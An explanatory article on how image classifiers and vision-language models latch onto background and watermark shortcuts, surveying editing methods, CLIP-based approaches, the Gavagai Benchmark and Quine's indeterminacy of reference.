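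Alavi tested these predictions on the watermarked version of Waterbirds, where a faint "© PHOTOSTOCK" mark matches the label in 90% of the training pictures. Neutralising only the background lowered accuracy on pictures with the wrong watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Neutralising only the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with the wrong background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with only the background neutralised, to 85.8% with only the watermark neutralised, and to 98.2% with both neutralised.

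The effect was much larger on the cat and dog pictures with eight artificial shortcuts. Neutralising four of them taught the network to ignore those four, but lowered its average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on pictures whose only wrong shortcuts were among the other four.

Removing shortcuts also lowers accuracy when the object is hard to recognise. On the cat and dog pictures with four shortcuts, neutralising all four reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 73.0% on pictures with the usual mix. The shortcuts had let the network correctly classify animals it couldn't otherwise identify.

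### Choosing which cues to edit

The 98.2% on the watermarked Waterbirds comes from PEEL ("Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn"), Alavi's procedure for deciding which edits to use. The developer supplies a list of possible edits, and PEEL applies each to a sample of pictures. It keeps the types that move the classifier's scores clearly more than harmless changes do. It then checks 50 edited pictures of each remaining type and drops the type if its share of faulty edits could plausibly exceed 15%. Finally, it retrains the network with the remaining edits and repeats these steps until it finds no new shortcut.

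On the watermarked Waterbirds, the list included a deliberately bad edit that pasted in a bird of the other class and kept the old label. This edit changed the scores a lot, so PEEL first selected it along with the background and the watermark. The check then rejected it because all 50 edited pictures were faulty. Without the check, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

The result also holds for other networks. Alavi trained six, from a small ResNet to a large CLIP model, on the same pictures. Their worst-group accuracy was between 54.7% and 85.4% after ordinary training and between 97.1% and 99.4% with PEEL. Larger networks did better after ordinary training but still used both shortcuts.

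These figures depend on exact edits, which are possible here because Alavi assembled the pictures from separate birds, scenes and watermarks. A developer with ordinary photographs has to locate the object in each one first, and may do so inaccurately.

### Why a few faulty edits do so much harm

A faulty edit changes the object but keeps its label. If an image editor turns a cow into something like a camel and the picture is still labelled "cow", the classifier learns that the animal's shape is unreliable. Any shortcut the edit left in place still matches the label, so it looks more reliable by comparison.

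In the three-cue example, neutralising the background leaves weights of 2.20 for the object and 1.73 for the watermark. If 5% of the edits are faulty, the object agrees with the label in 86% of the pictures instead of 90%, and its weight falls to 1.82. If 6.25% are faulty, it agrees in only 85%, the same as the watermark, and the classifier can no longer correctly classify pictures with the wrong watermark. If training had also neutralised the watermark, the limit on faulty edits would be 50%, because the object would have no competitor.

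The effect can be even stronger when the object and the remaining shortcut otherwise both match the label perfectly. A single faulty picture labelled "cow" that has the cow watermark but no cow can then rule out the animal as the meaning of the label, just as a single picture of a cow on a beach can rule out the grass. In one of Alavi's simulations, worst-group accuracy fell to zero once the classifier had fitted one faulty picture among 1,000.

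Alavi deliberately made one in twenty edits to the watermarked Waterbirds faulty. With only the background neutralised, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Among pictures in which Alavi had replaced the bird with one of the other class, the share that the network classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%.

Alavi originally calculated a limit of 10% faulty edits for this experiment, which was too high. Only 21% of the birds are waterbirds, so a waterbird starts with a vote of about 1.3 against it. Including this vote lowers the limit to 3%, which fits the result, but Alavi made the correction after seeing that result.

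The extra loss, which penalizes the network for giving different answers before and after an edit, makes the problem worse. If an edit has replaced a gull with a sparrow, this loss trains the network to give the same answer for both birds. When one edit in ten was faulty, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the extra loss and 96.9% without it.

Automatic checks can miss faulty edits. Alavi trained a program to find edits that changed a classifier's answers and used CLIP to check that the right animal was still there. On the cat and dog pictures, the program learned to cover 70% to 99% of the image with a nearly fixed pattern. CLIP could answer only "cat" or "dog", not "neither", and it accepted 79% of the edits that had altered the animal.

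### When the editor doesn't change the shortcut

Developers don't always know which edits to test, so MD-PEEL, an extension of PEEL, generates suggestions from the classifier's results. A vision-language model describes the pictures that the classifier gets wrong or is least sure about, and the ones it gets right most confidently. Another model turns the differences between the two sets of descriptions into possible shortcuts, such as "waterfront scenes" or "a forested environment". MD-PEEL then tests each suggestion by adding or removing the cue.

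Alavi tried this with two kinds of editing tool. One was a set of exact edits made for each benchmark, and a language model chose the edit that fitted the suggestion. The other was an image generator that followed the suggestion as a written instruction. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
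| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| Spawrious (harder version) | 34.1% | 46.5% | – |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | – |

Alavi concludes that the editing tool was the bottleneck, not the discovery of shortcuts. The first row doesn't establish this by itself, because the runs with generated edits never settled on the watermark as a shortcut. The second row is better evidence, because MD-PEEL identified the background, the only planted shortcut in plain Waterbirds, in every run with either tool, and the runs with generated edits still did 13.5 points worse.

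Damage to the object can't explain the difference, because only one of the 6,922 accepted edits on the two bird benchmarks and UrbanCars altered the object. Alavi protected the object in these edits after an early test in which an editor that redraws the whole picture altered it in at least 75% of cases.

Many edits left the shortcut in place. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. That range somewhat understates the editor's success, because some instructions, such as adding a sailboat, weren't meant to replace the scene. But in a separate test on Waterbirds, with direct instructions to change the background, only 53% of the accepted edits produced the intended type. None of the three editors Alavi tried could reliably add or remove a watermark, and the best succeeded in at most 9% of attempts.

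An edit that leaves the background unchanged has much the same effect as no edit, so the model still relies on the shortcut to some extent. AutoBackSwap largely avoids this by pasting in a background from another photograph instead of generating one. It reached about 93% on Waterbirds, compared with 80.0% for the generated edits, and the two studies had similar results for ordinary training. However, someone has to suspect in advance that the background is a shortcut and spend a few hours marking birds.

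Some shortcuts are hard to edit without also changing the feature the label describes. In CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for hair colour, an editor that changes a face from male to female may easily change the hair too. The automatic check rejected the direct gender edit for this reason, and in two of the three runs it rejected every suggestion that had passed the earlier test. In those two runs, MD-PEEL had no edits to train with and returned the original classifier.

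## Using words the model already knows

In the methods described so far, the label "waterbird" is only a code. If developers replaced it with "class 1" on every picture, ordinary training would produce the same network. A vision-language model has already been trained on many captions containing words such as "duck" and "gull", so it may associate these words with the bird rather than the lake before it receives any pictures from Waterbirds.

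### Comparing a picture with a caption

CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a short text into a list with the same number of entries. CLIP treats both lists as vectors, scales them to length 1, and measures their similarity by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The similarity is 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

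To classify birds with CLIP, a user writes one text for each label, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". CLIP then picks the label whose text is more similar to the picture. The vectors for the two texts act as a last layer, because they assign a weight to each feature of the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled pictures from the task.

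CLIP learned to match pictures with text by training on captioned pictures from the web. Each training step takes a batch of these and adjusts the network so that it represents each picture as more similar to its own caption and less similar to the others. If a batch contains the captions "a duck on a lawn" and "a dog on a lawn", the network has to recognise the duck. If the other captions are all about kitchens and football matches, it can match a picture of a duck on a pond to its caption by the water alone.

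Captions can therefore help with the gavagai problem in a way that single labels can't, because they often name the scene as well as the object. The combinations vary, much as the pairs of shapes varied in the experiment with infants. A model trained on captioned photographs of cows on beaches, and of meadows without cows, can learn which word goes with which thing. But captioned data contains correlations too. Most photographs of ducks probably show water, whether or not the caption mentions it, so the model can still learn to associate "duck" with water.

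In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested whether such models represent a picture as the sum of an object and a background. They made 300,000 pictures by pasting objects onto unrelated backgrounds, then compared each picture's vector with the sum of the vectors for its object and background. The average similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for similar networks trained on ImageNet labels.

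The same test on pairs of words, such as "bird" and "swamp", gave 0.90 for CLIP's text network. This is weak evidence that the phrase vector combines both words. The vectors for the separate words had an average similarity of 0.61, so a phrase vector identical to the one for "bird" would also have scored about √((1 + 0.61)/2), or 0.90. The picture scores have the same weakness if the vectors for objects and scenes are similar. Plots of CLIP's picture vectors are more direct evidence that it encodes the background strongly, because the pictures group first by background and then by type of bird.

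If the sum is a fair approximation, it explains how the background can determine the label. In a picture of a duck in a forest, for example, the duck might contribute 0.15 to the similarity with "a photo of a waterbird" and 0.12 to that with "a photo of a landbird", while the forest contributes 0.08 and 0.13. The totals would be 0.23 and 0.25, so CLIP would label the picture "landbird" even though the duck itself adds more to the waterbird score. Kirichenko and colleagues found that scores add in much the same way in networks trained on Waterbirds.

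### Waterbirds without further training

Zero-shot models do badly on the worst group in Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas report worst-group accuracy of 51.3% for one version of CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2. Roder and Schweighofer tested a much larger CLIP, trained on 2 billion captioned pictures, and got 31.5%. Published worst-group results for ordinary training on Waterbirds are mostly between 60% and 85%.

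The words "landbird" and "waterbird" may be part of the problem. People rarely write "landbird" in a caption, and both labels contain the name of a background, which could lead the model to rely on the scenery. Dog breeds have more familiar names, and the large CLIP did much better on Spawrious, where the task is to tell four breeds apart. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4% across the benchmark's six versions. On one of the harder versions, it scored 79.9%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary training and 64.3% for AutoBackSwap.

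Roder and Schweighofer think CLIP did well because dogs are common in its training data and these breeds aren't strongly linked to particular backgrounds. If so, the captioned pictures already contained plenty of exceptions to any link between breed and background, such as labradors in snow and on beaches. Spawrious creates its spurious correlation in its own training set, so a model that never trains on that set can't learn it.

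### Describing the background

A user who suspects that the background is misleading CLIP can mention the background in the texts. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares plain texts with four longer ones, such as "a photo of a landbird in water", that cover every combination of bird and background. We might expect the two texts with the right background to differ only in the bird, so that the bird decides the answer. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

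| Model | Bird only | Bird and background |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 41.4% | 43.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 31.9% | 10.4% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 35.4% | 49.8% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 29.4% |

Describing the background helped two of the models and hurt the other three, two of them badly. (Another table in the same paper gives 31.9% instead of 10.4% for the second model, but that row seems to repeat the results for the plain texts.)

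CLIP often rated pictures of waterbirds on land about as similar to "a photo of a landbird in water" as to "a photo of a waterbird in land". The two texts contain the same parts, "water", "land" and "bird", in a different order. A text network that is not very sensitive to word order would barely distinguish them, although the experiment doesn't show that this caused the similar scores.

Small changes in wording can also have a large effect on accuracy. PerceptionCLIP, an earlier method, uses text to infer the background, then takes the background into account when classifying the object. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that its worst-group accuracy was 59.8% when the background texts began with "A photo with a spurious feature" and 23.4% when they were just the background's name.

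A different method, Orth-Cali, removes the background from the text vectors. It finds the directions that correspond to words for the background and projects them out of the label texts' vectors. In the same comparison, it raised worst-group accuracy on ViT-L/14 from 31.9% to 58.9%.

The density-aware translation of the title (DAT) does better still, but it relies on more than words. It uses 56 reference pictures from each of the four groups. For each new picture, it calculates four scores in three steps:

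1. Measure the picture's similarity to the text for the group, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land".
2. Find the ten reference pictures in that group with the most similar vectors. Divide the new picture's distance from its tenth-nearest reference picture by the corresponding distance for each of the ten, and average the results. The average is about 1 if the picture fits in with the group, and larger if it is an outlier.
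3. Divide the similarity from the first step by the tenth power of this average.

The method then chooses the label using these scores and an average for each kind of bird. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.26 to the text for landbirds on water and 0.25 to the text for waterbirds on land. If its outlier measure is 1.05 for the first group and 1.00 for the second, the first score becomes 0.26/1.05¹⁰, or about 0.16, and the second stays at 0.25. A 5% difference in how well the picture fits the reference pictures therefore outweighs the higher text similarity for landbirds.

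DAT raised worst-group accuracy on the ViT-L/14 model from 31.9% to 83.3%. Its developers call it zero-shot because it never changes the model's weights. But it needs 224 reference pictures with group labels, including all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. That is as many labelled pictures as Idrissi and colleagues used to train a whole network to 89.1%. A version of DAT that infers the backgrounds from text but still uses the bird labels scored 79.8%.

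### Asking the model to ignore it

CLIP can't follow an instruction to ignore the background, because it would treat the instruction as part of a caption. Some newer vision-language models can read a question about a picture and write an answer. Roder and Schweighofer asked one of these, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, whether each Waterbirds picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species, and added "Ignore the background for your answer." Its accuracy was 70.6% on the worst group and 86.5% on average, compared with 31.5% and 60.0% for the large CLIP.

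The researchers say performance drops significantly without the instruction. The comparison with CLIP doesn't measure that effect, because the models differ in many other ways. Qwen3-VL-Thinking can reason before it answers, for instance by identifying the species and then recalling where that species lives. The instruction also specified which cue to distrust, so whoever wrote it had to know about the shortcut first.

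Even with the instruction, 29.4% of the answers for the worst group were wrong by the benchmark's labels. Some of these answers may be correct, because Waterbirds labels meadowlarks and some other landbirds as waterbirds. With the same instruction on Spawrious, Qwen3-VL-Thinking scored between 72.8% and 85.7% on the worst group, below CLIP on all six versions.

### When bird and background always match

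Instead of changing the texts, Zaazou and Thomas retrain CLIP's picture network to ignore backgrounds before it sees the Waterbirds training set. Their method, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), has three steps:

1. Cut out a bird and paste it onto ten random scenes. Average the vectors that the original network gives to the ten pictures, and scale the result to length 1. This is the bird's "anchor".
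2. Paste the same bird onto more random scenes, and train the network to give each of these pictures a vector close to the anchor. The loss is 1 minus the similarity between the two.
3. Freeze the network and fit a new last layer to the Waterbirds training set.

If each picture's vector is roughly the sum of a bird part and a scene part, averaging keeps the bird part and replaces the ten scene parts with something close to an average scene. This average scene is nearly the same for all birds, so it doesn't help distinguish them. In practice, averaging matters less than we would expect from this argument. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 87.1% with only one scene per anchor, compared with 92.1% with sixteen.

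The table shows worst-group accuracy when the background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of the Waterbirds training pictures. The control was trained in the ordinary way to label the same pasted pictures BAP used as "waterbird" or "landbird". It then also got a new last layer.

| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, new last layer | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
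| Control with the same pasted pictures | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

BAP does about as well without any exceptions in the Waterbirds training set as with them. By the time the last layer trains on the matching pictures, the features contain so little of the background that the layer can hardly learn the shortcut.

This is consistent with the proof by Lin and colleagues that images and labels alone can't identify the right cue, because BAP gets extra information from the pasted pictures. The main experiments used about 5,000 birds from CUB, each with an exact outline, and scenes from 50 categories in Places. Waterbirds is built from the same two collections. Zaazou and Thomas left out every bird in the validation and test sets, so the remaining birds are probably mostly those in the Waterbirds training set. The network has therefore trained on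 thousands of exceptions before it reaches a training set that has none. As in the editing methods, a person decided that changing the scene should not change the bird's identity.

Much of this work is avoidable. Worst-group accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the full result with only 50 cut-out birds, each pasted onto at least 16 scenes. Rectangular boxes, which include some of the original scenery, gave 82.5%, compared with 91.6% for exact outlines in the same experiment.

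BAP's advantage over the control also depends on the starting weights. With OpenAI's original CLIP weights, the control reached 87.4% on the fully matched version and BAP reached 91.1%. With weights trained on the DataComp dataset, the control reached 63.6% and BAP 91.8%. The control may do worse partly because its last layer trains on the matching pictures and can learn to rely on the background again. A model can also pass 90% on this test without having learned any words. AutoBackSwap, which trains its final classifier on recombined pictures, reached 92.2% with an ordinary ResNet-50.

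CLIP's earlier training mattered more on other photographs than on Waterbirds. In one experiment, Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%. On real photographs of other pairs of birds, it was 11.7% and 7.1%. So the network had learned to ignore the Waterbirds backgrounds but had lost features it needed for the other photographs.

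Classifying by text alone also remained difficult after BAP. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 72.1% for CLIP and from 50.9% to 59.1% for SigLIP 2, but both stayed far below the results with a new last layer. Even with most of the background removed from the picture vectors, "a photo of a waterbird" poorly describes what separates the two sets of birds.

BAP makes the network much less useful for other tasks. CLIP's accuracy at recognising pictures of the ocean fell from 81% to 1%, and for classrooms from 93% to 0%. The protection is also easily lost. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when Zaazou and Thomas later trained the whole network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. They note that BAP works only when the shortcut and the object occupy different parts of the picture, so it wouldn't help with hair colour and gender in CelebA.

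### Shortcuts in other tests

Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, but vision-language models also rely on backgrounds in real photographs. CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings, such as polar bears on ice and on grass. Zaazou and Thomas used two pairs of similar birds from it (brambling and bulbul, ptarmigan and prairie chicken) and made the background match the species in every training picture. BAP, trained on the pasted CUB birds, improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original networks for both pairs.

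The improvement was larger for vehicles in NICO++, another collection of real photographs. All the cars in the training set were on grass and all the trucks on water. BAP raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by 30 points, although the vehicles BAP itself had been trained on included no trucks. These gains suggest that the background was causing many of the original errors. The tests are severe, however, because the last layer was trained on pictures with no exceptions to the pairing of object and background.

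People's surroundings can mislead the models too. Zaazou and Thomas pasted pictures of men and women into kitchens and onto construction sites and used CLIP to classify each person's gender. Without further training, CLIP was right 71.4% of the time on average but only 48.3% in the worst group. Some of the labels used to score it may be wrong, because they came from a larger CLIP model given each person on a plain grey background. After CLIP's last layer was trained on pictures with only women in kitchens and only men on construction sites, worst-group accuracy was 5.3%, compared with 74.7% with BAP.

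The choice of web collection doesn't seem to make much difference. Zaazou and Thomas compared four CLIP models of the same size, trained on different collections of captioned pictures. With a new last layer fitted to the fully matched version of Waterbirds, all four had worst-group accuracy between 19.6% and 22.3%.

A low score for one group isn't always good evidence of a shortcut. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, on chest X-rays grouped by diagnosis and the patient's sex. Its average accuracy was 61.8%, and its accuracy on the worst group was 44.8%. But the percentages suggest the worst group had only about 29 X-rays, and a model this inaccurate could easily do worse on one small group by chance.

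### Learning a new word from one picture

The tests above use words that were probably in the model's training data. The Gavagai Benchmark of November 2026 instead tests whether a model can learn a new concept from examples. Its artificial pictures combine eight animal shapes, five skin textures and five patterns to make animals such as a horse with sheep's wool and tiger stripes. Ogata and colleagues generated 1,600 pictures with an image model and kept the 1,103 that passed human review.

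In each of the 1,809 tasks, called episodes, the model sees one positive picture and one to five negative ones. It then classifies eight new pictures, two of which are positive. Suppose the positive picture shows the woolly striped horse and the label refers to its shape. A single negative picture of a woolly striped pig rules out both the wool and the stripes. In other episodes, the model has to combine two negatives, such as a woolly pig with spots, which rules out the wool, and a scaly pig with stripes, which rules out the stripes. The same positive picture also appears in episodes where the label refers to the texture or the pattern, so a model can't do well by always choosing the shape.

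The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive pictures and on negative ones. A model that always answers "negative" gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The table gives the scores for the two commercial models, the largest model from each of three open-weight families (whose weights anyone can download), and CLIP. CLIP was given no text. It classified a picture as positive if it was more similar to the positive example than it was, on average, to the negative examples.

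| Model | Artificial pictures, no hint | Artificial pictures, with hint | Newly described species, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.748 | 0.904 | 0.852 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.714 | 0.886 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.551 | 0.659 | 0.854 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.605 | 0.671 | 0.834 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.584 | 0.617 | 0.847 |
| CLIP, by similarity | 0.608 | – | 0.722 |

As a hint, the models were told to consider shape, texture and pattern, and that exactly one of these mattered. With the hint, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra did well, but all 16 open-weight models scored between 0.51 and 0.67. Without it, the two commercial models' scores fell by 0.16 and 0.17, and the three open-weight models in the table did no better than CLIP's simple comparison.

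Ogata and colleagues conclude that even strong models struggle to work out which kinds of attribute to consider. But the scores without the hint also reflect a gap in the task. If a label can mean a combination, the woolly striped pig doesn't rule out "woolly horse", just as an empty meadow doesn't rule out "cow on grass". A model that takes the label to mean "woolly horse" will reject a scaly horse, which the benchmark counts as positive, without making a logical mistake. This problem affects every positive test picture.

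The researchers therefore tested the two parts of the hint separately on six open-weight models. The baseline instruction said that a single hidden rule explains all the labels, and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.631 with it. Naming the three kinds of attribute raised this to 0.656, while saying that only one property mattered lowered it to 0.593. Each part helped Qwen3-VL 32B, and both together helped most. So the ambiguity doesn't explain the whole effect for these two models. The researchers didn't run this test on the commercial models, whose losses were the largest.

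Some models misread the pictures, and others fail to draw the right conclusion from them. When the researchers replaced the pictures with correct written descriptions, InternVL3.5 38B improved from 0.617 to 0.959, so its main problem was recognising the attributes. Qwen3-VL 32B reached only 0.777 with the descriptions, but it classified every picture correctly when the researchers also told it the rule, so its main remaining difficulty was inferring the rule.

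Combining evidence was especially hard for Gemma 4 31B. With written descriptions, it scored 0.954 when one negative example was enough to rule out the other attributes, but 0.717 when it had to combine two. The commercial models, which worked from pictures, had little trouble with this. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.906 when one example was enough and 0.902 when it had to combine two.

Splitting the task into steps can help. In one procedure, a model proposes up to five rules, checks each rule against each example, and then applies the best one. This raised Qwen3-VL 32B's score from 0.551 to 0.693 without a hint, a larger gain than the hint gave. The separate steps make the model carry out the elimination rule explicitly.

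The second part of the benchmark uses photographs of 297 species, nearly all of them animals, from articles published since 2025 that describe them as new. The species' names are unlikely to have appeared in the captions the models were trained on, and the benchmark doesn't use them. Each of the 1,480 episodes has one positive picture and three negatives. No list of attributes defines the right answer, and the examples don't always determine it.

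On these photographs, the commercial models no longer have an advantage. GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 0.862 and Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open-weight model, averaged 0.861. Overall resemblance is a better guide here than in the artificial pictures, where the researchers deliberately gave negatives the same texture or pattern as the positive example. BioCLIP 2, the species-naming model from the camera-trap tests, scored 0.784 using similarity alone.

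The task is harder when the negative species are more closely related. When they shared only the phylum, a very broad group such as the arthropods, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.975. When they shared the genus, it scored 0.757 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.762. The step-by-step procedure hardly helped within a genus, probably because the models couldn't detect the small differences well enough to propose the right rule.

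The models could have used the source of a photograph as a shortcut, because the positives came from scientific publications and many of the negatives from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. The positive and negative COVID-19 X-rays also came from different sources. Ogata and colleagues blacked out the backgrounds, which also removed any background shortcuts, and took some negatives from publications. The models wrongly accepted negatives from the two sources about equally often, so they don't seem to have used the source as a cue.

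## How far the comparison with gavagai holds

Quine used the word "gavagai" to argue that no evidence from a speaker's behaviour could ever settle what it refers to. The Gavagai Benchmark takes its name from his example, but its artificial puzzles have answers. Given that a label refers to a single attribute, the negative pictures rule out all candidates but one. Classifiers that confuse cows with grass would illustrate Quine's thesis only if no evidence could show which of the two their labels track, and testing them on a photograph of a cow on a beach usually shows this.

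### Who has to guess

Demichelis argues that machines face the same problem as Quine's linguist. If a vision system's training pictures always show wolves in snow, the label "wolf" could refer to the animal, the snow or something else in the scene. The system has no other concepts to draw on, so it adopts the interpretation that fits best, and "wolf" may come to refer to snow. Demichelis calls this problem the inscrutability of reference, also known as the indeterminacy of reference.

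The same article also puts engineers in the linguist's place, since they have to work out what the machine designates by "wolf". But the engineers have much better evidence than the machine, because they can test it on any picture they like, whereas it has only its training pictures. In the husky experiment, a set of new pictures was enough to show that the machine was relying on snow.

Demichelis suggests that "gavagai" could designate the rabbit's ears, its whiskers, its head or its posture. A linguist could test most of these. A speaker who says "gavagai" of both a sitting rabbit and a running one probably doesn't mean a posture. Checking whether the speaker also says it of a rabbit with its head down a burrow would help test for the ears and whiskers. These are examples of gavagai ambiguity, which further observations can reduce, whereas Quine chose his own examples so that no observation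 could separate them.

A definition in words can fail in the same ways as a set of examples. Demichelis retells the story that Plato defined man as a "featherless biped" and that Diogenes then brought in a plucked rooster. The rooster fits the definition but is not a man, much as an empty meadow has the grass but no cow. Demichelis adds that a man who has lost his legs is still a man, though no longer a biped. This case corresponds to the cow on the beach, which is still a cow though the grass is missing.

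From examples like these and from Wittgenstein's work, Demichelis concludes that complete transparency is a vain hope, because the meaning of a word lies in its use and no rule fully captures that use. This may be true of a full account of a network, but developers don't need one to find out whether a classifier relies on snow.

### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Quine suggested that "gavagai" might refer to something other than rabbits. It might apply to undetached rabbit parts, or to rabbit stages, which are brief segments of a rabbit's life. It might also name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a rabbit stage, undetached rabbit parts, a piece of the scattered object and a place where rabbithood appears. Any photograph of a rabbit must also show undetached rabbit parts.

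The linguist might try asking questions instead. Suppose the linguist touches the rabbit's ear, then its tail, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. The speaker says yes. This seems to rule out rabbit parts, because an ear and a tail are different parts. But the linguist had to translate the phrase for "is the same as" first, and that translation could be wrong too:

| Translation of "gavagai" | Translation of the phrase for sameness | Correct answer |
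|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Is the same as | Yes |
| Undetached rabbit part | Is part of the same rabbit as | Yes |

Both translations fit the speaker's answer. Quine argued that a linguist can always make compensating changes of this kind, because the words for sameness, plurals and counting depend on one another. Williams (2008) calls this Quine's "argument from below" in *Gavagai again*. The choice between the rival translations makes almost no difference to which sentences come out true, and Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which is correct.

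Quine's argument applies to the term "gavagai", not to the one-word sentence "Gavagai". A speaker assents to the sentence in some situations and dissents from it in others, and Quine called these responses its "stimulus meaning". The linguist can gather good evidence about them and translate the sentence as "A rabbit is there". The indeterminacy, which Quine located "not in resemblance, but in the anatomy of sentences", concerns which objects the term is true of.

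A classifier's label resembles the one-word sentence "Gavagai". The classifier gives "cow" to some whole pictures and not to others, and it has no words for "same", "two" or "another". A label that tracks grass will go to different pictures than one that tracks cows, so the two differ in stimulus meaning, which Quine thought evidence could settle. But no picture can settle whether the label refers to cows or to undetached cow parts, because the label would be the same for every picture under either interpretation. A program that also draws a box around each cow comes closer to pointing, but the box also encloses the cow's undetached parts.

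Quine also discussed two features that always occur together but that evidence could separate. His example is an old American nickel with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. A boy who has just learned this believes that all Indian nickels are buffalo nickels. If someone showed him a forged coin with the Indian's head on the front and something else on the back, he might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel and accept "Indian nickel" for this coin but not "buffalo nickel". An expert would call the coin a fake and accept neither.

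For the boy, the two phrases already differ in stimulus meaning even if he never comes across a forged coin, because stimulus meaning includes how he would respond to things he will never see. Similarly, a classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand already has a definite response to a cow on a beach, even though the training pictures don't settle which cue it should use. A developer can find out what that response is by making such a picture and showing it to the classifier.

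### What further pictures could settle

The documented cases differ in whether the training pictures, or any other pictures, could separate the possible meanings.

| Possible meanings | Do the training pictures separate them? | Could another picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or water scene, in the usual Waterbirds training set | Yes, there are about 240 exceptions | Yes |
| Cow or grass, when every cow is on grass and every camel on sand | No | Yes, a cow on a beach |
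| COVID-19 or the source of the X-ray, in the system that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt | No | Yes, a positive X-ray from the source of the negative ones |
| Cow or undetached cow part | No | No |

The gavagai problem doesn't explain the mistakes in the first row, because the exceptions in Waterbirds already rule out the background as the meaning of the label. A linguist who had heard "gavagai" 56 times with no grass in sight would presumably stop translating it as "grass". A more likely explanation is that the model memorised the exceptions.

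The comparison fits the second and third rows much better, because the examples there are ambiguous. Lin and colleagues prove that more data from the same mixture can't always help. Their result is narrower than Quine's thesis, though the two may sound alike, because it applies only to data from that mixture. Other evidence, such as a record of where each picture came from, can help settle the question.

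Only the last row is an example of Quine's thesis, and it makes no difference to how well the classifier works, because the same pictures should get the label whether "cow" refers to cows or to undetached cow parts.

Some pictures can separate two meanings of a label only after people have decided what they meant by it. A photograph of a realistic plastic cow would show whether a classifier's label covers everything shaped like a cow. But Quine notes that we knowingly call a statue of a horse a horse. Someone labeling photographs for a toy shop may want to call the plastic animal a cow, while someone counting cattle will not. If the developers have never considered such pictures, their intentions may not determine the right label.

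### A shared sense of similarity

Even a perfectly chosen set of examples does not determine the label of a new picture, because the learner also needs a way to judge which pictures are alike. Quine made this point in a later essay, "Natural Kinds", which the web page *Natural kind* quotes: "A standard of similarity is in some sense innate." A learner rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond the same way more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally alike, rewarding a response could not create a habit.

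In *Word and Object*, Quine gives a simple account of how society might teach the word "red", by rewarding learners who say it while looking at something red and penalising those who say it while looking at something else. Ordinary network training works in much the same way, with a lower loss as the reward and a higher loss as the penalty. But Quine's teacher and learner usually see the same red light and have similar senses, whereas a developer and a network may not share a standard of similarity even though they use the same pictures.

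A network's standard of similarity comes from its design and any earlier training. Ogata and colleagues tested three networks that classified the benchmark's artificial animals only by how similar the pictures were. The networks' balanced accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.75 when the label referred to the animal's shape, between 0.53 and 0.60 when it referred to skin texture, and about 0.54 when it referred to pattern. Guessing would give 0.5. These networks could learn a new label fairly well only if it matched their standard of similarity.

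Words can give vision-language models part of the missing standard. The benchmark did this with a hint about shape, texture and pattern, which helped the commercial models most. Ogata and colleagues also gave six open-weight models a complete list of the possible shapes, textures and patterns. This changed their scores by between −0.067 and +0.006 compared with the hint alone, so the list did not help. These results fit Quine's point that a learner needs to know in which respects things should be alike, although the hint also said that only one attribute mattered.

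Children tend to take a new word as the name of a whole object, not of its colour, one of its parts or the scene around it. Developmental psychologists call this the whole-object assumption. Adults usually do mean a whole object when they point at something and name it, so the child's guess is often right. A network under ordinary training may favour the scene instead.

The whole-object assumption makes communication easier, but it doesn't refute Quine's thesis. The learner brings this assumption to the evidence, just as Quine's linguist brings the maxim that leads to translating "gavagai" as "rabbit".

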